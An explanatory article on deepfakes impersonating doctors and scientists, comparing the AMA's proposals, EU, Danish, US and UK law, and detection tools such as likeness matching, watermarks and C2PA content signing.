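A doctor who finds a fake video of herself has to get a platform to remove it, and she may also have to prove what she really said, which takes different tools. In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) set out what it wants lawmakers and platforms to do about deepfakes of physicians. Most of its requests would need new laws, and the existing laws and bills closest to what it asks for leave out some of the cases that matter most for expert consensus.

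### What the AMA wants

The main request is a ban on using a physician's identity without consent in AI-generated or altered content that falsely conveys their endorsement, authorship or medical judgment and is likely to mislead a reasonable patient about a health decision. Omitting a clear label would count towards a finding of deception. Consent would have to be specific to AI and revocable, so a hospital could not rely on an employment contract or a general media release.

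Platforms, hospitals and AI companies would share the work of prevention. They would label AI content, add a digital watermark, offer fast reporting and takedown, and keep logs of how a fake was made and spread. The framework calls for "defined timelines" but gives no number of hours. Health advertisers would have to confirm a doctor's consent before using their name. A federal agency would investigate, seek fines and publish a yearly report on impersonations and how well takedown works. That report would be valuable because the evidence on removal times now comes from single cases, such as the Taylor-Robinson clips, which stayed up for six weeks.

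The AMA argues that existing privacy, employment and intellectual property laws do not adequately cover these fakes. It doesn't explain how each law falls short, but Taylor-Robinson's case suggests why. His conference talk was public, so the footage revealed nothing private. Copyright in the footage probably belongs to whoever filmed it, and employment law does not apply to a stranger on TikTok.

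The New Zealand eye surgeon Divya Perumal contacted the police, the national online safety agency and two professional bodies about the fake interview with her, according to SmarterArticles. She also tried to report it to Meta, but the company's form required the address of a post, and the fake was a paid advertisement without one. The AMA wants identity protection to be the default, without doctors having to watch for fakes. For now, doctors do this themselves, and Shryock (2026) reports in *AI is impersonating doctors* that many are unsure what protections they have. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, warned in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* that patients harmed by a fake's advice could sue the real doctor.

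### Labels in Europe and a likeness right in Denmark

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark the output so that software can detect it, and requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. The European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on the market, so the marking duty is at most four months old.

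These duties apply to deepfakes of anyone, from film stars to obscure professors. But they don't give the person shown a right to have the clip removed, and a properly labelled fake complies with them. Removal falls under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a timely way but sets no general deadline in hours.

Denmark's government wants to go further and ban people from sharing lifelike digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. It introduced a bill in October, following a broad political agreement in June 2025, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The bill aims to protect everyone, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), so a scientist would not need to be famous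 to be covered. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, wants technology companies to remove illegal deepfakes quickly and hopes the law can take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill still needed parliament's approval when she introduced it.

### The American bill

The closest American equivalent is the NO FAKES Act, which the AMA supports. It would give every person a property right in digital replicas of their voice and face. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) lists eight sponsors from each party. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked the bill on the Senate floor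 on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The text that the sponsors put to the committee, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), works like copyright takedown:

1. The person in the fake, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a signed notice with enough information to find the material. Her university could do this for her, and the bill does not insist on a web address.
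2. The platform removes the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", or loses its protection from liability.
3. Sites built on users' uploads must also remove exact copies that people post after the notice.
4. She can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the platform identify whoever posted the fake.

The bill sets no deadline in hours for removing a fake, whereas the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law on intimate images, gives platforms 48 hours. The bill instead tries to create urgency through damages. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply would owe $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per fake, a limit it would reach after 150 displays. A platform that did make the effort would owe $25,000 per fake, and an individual forger $5,000. The victim could instead claim her actual losses and the forger's profits if they were higher. Referral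 codes on supplement links might then be evidence of those profits.

A person does not have to be famous to use the right, since the bill defines an individual as "a human being, living or dead". Little-known people have weaker protection, however, because the bill excuses a purely coincidental resemblance if the person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. A forger who names the professor could hardly claim coincidence, but one who uses her face for an invented "Dr Vega" might try.

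A larger gap is that the bill covers only voices and faces, not writing. It would not cover the article published under Spinellis's name or the studies credited to Katherine Keyes. In *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk*, Narang (2026) quotes Shannon Curtis, an AMA policy director, saying that doctors are finding their names on academic papers "that they had no part of". The AMA's own ban would include false authorship, but it protects only physicians and only where a patient might be misled, so neither measure would cover a paper forged in a climatologist's name.

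### State laws and British law

Some American states, including California, Oregon and Nebraska, have laws targeting companies whose chatbots practise medicine or pretend to be human professionals, according to Narang. Axios reports that Pennsylvania's medical board told a company to stop after its chatbot claimed to have a medical licence. These laws would be more useful against an invented doctor, whom the NO FAKES Act does not cover because nobody's likeness is at stake. They do little for a real doctor whose face appears in a video, and nothing for climatologists, who have no licence to protect. Axios also reports that California was debating an explicit ban on doctor deepfakes. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, lists pre-emption of future state laws among the bill's effects, so passing it could stop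 other states from trying something stronger. Curtis still prefers federal action, for consistency.

Britain has no law specifically on likeness. *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS on the Taylor-Robinson case, lists older laws that might apply, including privacy, defamation, consumer protection and "passing off", which means falsely presenting goods as someone else's or as endorsed by them. It suggests that both creators and platforms could be held to account. These laws cover any scientist in principle, but passing off requires a reputation that has value to customers, and defamation requires serious harm to the victim's reputation, which a clip about hot flushes may not cause. The scientist also has to find the forger and pay for a lawyer. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, by Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), calls libel law and broadcasting regulation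 "outdated and largely ineffective" against such material. The team includes staff of Full Fact, which has dealt with many of these cases.

| Law or bill | Who must act | How fast | Does it cover a scientist who is not famous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | AI companies and professional users, by marking and disclosing | No removal duty | Yes, but she has no claim of her own |
| Danish bill, before parliament | People who share fakes, and platforms | "Quickly" | Yes |
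| NO FAKES Act, blocked in the Senate | Platforms, after a notice | As soon as feasible | Yes, for voice and face but not writing |
| US state laws on AI clinicians | Chatbot companies | No removal duty | No, they protect professional titles |
| UK law | The victim, by suing, or a regulator | No fixed time | In principle |

### The case against quick removal

Any rule that removes fakes quickly will sometimes remove lawful speech, such as a comedian's imitation of a scientist or a campaigner's obvious fake of a tobacco-funded researcher. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that open-internet groups objected to earlier drafts of the act because they gave people no formal way to contest the removal of material they had posted.

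The 2026 version of the bill adds a counter-notice, in which the poster can claim that the removal was a mistake, that the person consented, or that an exception applies. The exceptions include genuine news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) writes that the platform then restores the material if nobody sues within 14 days, though the bill's text lets the platform choose whether to restore it. Lying in a notice or counter-notice costs at least $25,000, as does sending one without considering in good faith whether an exception applies.

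That answers the objection only in part. A counter-notice needs a signature notarized in person, a contact address and consent to be sued in an American court. These requirements are meant to deter supplement sellers, and few will meet them, but an anonymous satirist may not either. The platform also has more reason to remove a clip than to keep it, because it risks damages if it leaves a fake up, while the bill sets no penalty for taking a parody down. A platform that reasonably believes a clip isn't a digital replica owes only actual damages, but a parody usually is a replica, so this relief would rarely help.

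Denmark's bill allows satire and social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. A deepfake of a doctor jokingly telling people to stop taking insulin would probably not be protected. This limit makes sense for medicine, but somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation, and the official answer may change when a disease is new.

Labels don't remove anything, so the objection to Europe's labelling rules is different. Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt in August 2026 that the AI Act is aimed at a threat that never really materialised, and that its burden falls mostly on people who use AI properly. The British figures partly support him. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues assessed 112 fact-checks of suspected AI content that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 of the claims had little or no potential to cause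 specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. The other 46 did have that potential, including some risk to health. The researchers conclude that policy should separate harmful fakes from inconsequential ones. The AMA's test of whether a reasonable patient would be misled does this better than a general duty to label.

Under the NO FAKES Act, labelling a video as fake would not be a defence in an American court. That seems right for a fake scientist, because many people still rely on a video they know is fake.

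### Matching faces and files

Laws of this kind only help someone who knows that the fake exists. Duncan Selbie did not know that there were eight fakes of him. Likeness matching is meant to find such fakes, and YouTube began offering it to some creators in October 2025. A creator proves who she is with an identity document and a short video of her face. Software turns her face into a set of numbers and compares them with the faces in new uploads. She then sees a list of possible matches and decides which to report.

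A good deepfake and a real recording both match her face, so the tool can't tell them apart and she has to sort them herself. She would also have to review false matches. If a platform receives 20 million videos a day and the software wrongly matches one in a million to a particular professor, she would get 20 false alarms every day, perhaps for one actual deepfake a month. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fakes.

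Scientists also have to enrol, which Selbie, who doesn't use social media, and Taylor-Robinson, who did not use TikTok, would have been unlikely to do. A match on one platform also does nothing about copies on another. When it launched, YouTube's tool compared faces but not voices, so it would have missed the fake video of Ronald Hutton, in which the only image of his face was genuine and the voice that followed was forged.

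File matching, the method in the NO FAKES Act, is simpler. The platform computes a "digital fingerprint" of a reported file, a short code that is practically unique to it, and blocks later uploads with the same code. The bill requires near-certainty that the code will not match a different file, which protects lawful videos from mistaken removal. But with the cryptographic codes that the bill gives as its example, cropping a few pixels or trimming half a second produces an entirely new code, so the altered copy is not blocked. Platforms may choose methods that tolerate such changes, but eight different clips would still require eight notices.

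### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output. Google's SynthID, for example, makes faint changes to pixels or sound that a detector can find but people don't notice. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues think it can help expert users, and report that Google has announced partnerships with OpenAI and Nvidia to spread watermarks more widely.

Text has no pixels to alter, so companies adjust the choice of words. A chatbot picks each word from several likely candidates. In one simple scheme, a secret key marks half of the candidates at each step as "favoured", and the model chooses those slightly more often. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. For example, the model might pick a favoured word 60% of the time, while a human, who doesn't know the key, would do so 50% of the time.

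| Text | Favoured words expected from AI | Favoured words expected from a human | How often a human reaches the AI's figure by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 60 | 50, give or take 5 | About 1 in 40 |
| 400 words | 240 | 200, give or take 10 | About 1 in 30,000 |

A whole article is therefore easy to identify, but a 30-second script of about 75 words is not. If somebody paraphrases the 400-word text and removes half of its watermark, the count drops to about 220, and the evidence is no better than for 100 words.

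Anthropic described such a watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, and Google seems to have already been doing something similar with Gemini, according to Masnick. He thinks Anthropic's version is broader than the law requires. The watermark could have shown that a chatbot wrote the article credited to Spinellis, but not that Spinellis had nothing to do with it, because a professor who asks Claude to polish a paragraph may get the same mark. It doesn't show who approved the words, which is what matters when a scientist has been impersonated.

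A missing watermark means even less. A forger can use a model that adds none, or delete the watermarking code from a downloaded model. If half of the suspicious clips of a scientist are fake and 60% of the fakes carry a mark that survives, a clip with no mark still has a 29% chance of being fake. Indicator's tests showed that platforms also often fail to use the marks they have.

Expert analysis often cannot confirm that AI was used. Full Fact's checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases, and almost certain in another 13. Some of the remaining items may not have been made with AI, so they can't all be counted as failures to detect it. Still, a scientist who tells a platform "this is a deepfake" will often have no technical proof.

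### Signing what is genuine

The other approach leaves fakes alone and authenticates real statements. The main standard is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies. In outline, it works like this:

1. A camera or editing program computes a code from the contents of the file.
2. It writes a record containing that code, the device or software, and any edits.
3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate links the key to a named organisation or product.
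4. The viewer's software recomputes the code and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If someone changes the video after it is signed, the codes no longer match. A forger can't produce a valid signature from, say, the University of Liverpool without stealing its key.

The record's main weakness is that it is usually stored inside the file. Many platforms strip such data when they process an upload, and a screenshot or screen recording does not preserve it. A genuine video can therefore reach viewers with no more proof of its origin than a forged one. Some systems add a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record, which helps if the platform looks for it. The signature also shows only who signed the file and what happened to it afterwards. If a forger uses a camera that signs its recordings to film a deepfake playing on a screen, the recording will have a valid signature.

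The AMA's list consists almost entirely of measures against fakes, such as labels, watermarks and takedown. Nothing in it would help a doctor prove that a genuine recording is hers. Without such proof, anyone exploiting the liar's dividend can claim that the recording was forged with a model that adds no watermark. A valid signature would show that the recording is hers, and it would also support a scientist's denial of an earlier fake.

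Medical associations could sign their surveys in the same way. A signature from the Czech Medical Chamber, for example, would let a journalist confirm in seconds that a chart of doctors' views came from the Chamber. Most people would never check, so the benefit depends on platforms displaying the result.

Signing puts people who can't do it at a disadvantage. If audiences come to expect a signature, they may distrust a real recording from a hospital worker's old phone because it is unsigned. Someone who leaks a recording may also have good reasons not to attach their identity to it.

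### Looking it up

The simplest check needs no new technology. A reader who doubts a statement can look at the scientist's page on her university's website or call the press office. This works for text, video and papers in obscure journals. Reporters checked the Leipzig Declaration by phone in the 1990s, and NOTUS did much the same with the authors cited in the MAHA report.

Proving what a scientist said depends on checking the right page. Vasant Dhar's Google Scholar profile listed a paper he had not written, because software compiles those profiles. A forger can also clone a hospital's website, so the reader has to find the page independently instead of following a link in the suspicious post.

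If the page doesn't mention a clip, readers also can't tell whether the clip is real, because a university can't list everything its professor has not said and may not know about a fake for weeks. A short standing statement avoids some of this problem. Jin-Shing Chen's notice, "I do not sell medicine", covers every future advertisement without naming any. A climatologist could similarly keep a dated summary of her views on her university's page. Anyone who suspected a clip in which she denied the consensus could check it against the summary, and Doss and colleagues' survey suggests that knowing a speaker's views helps people spot a fake.
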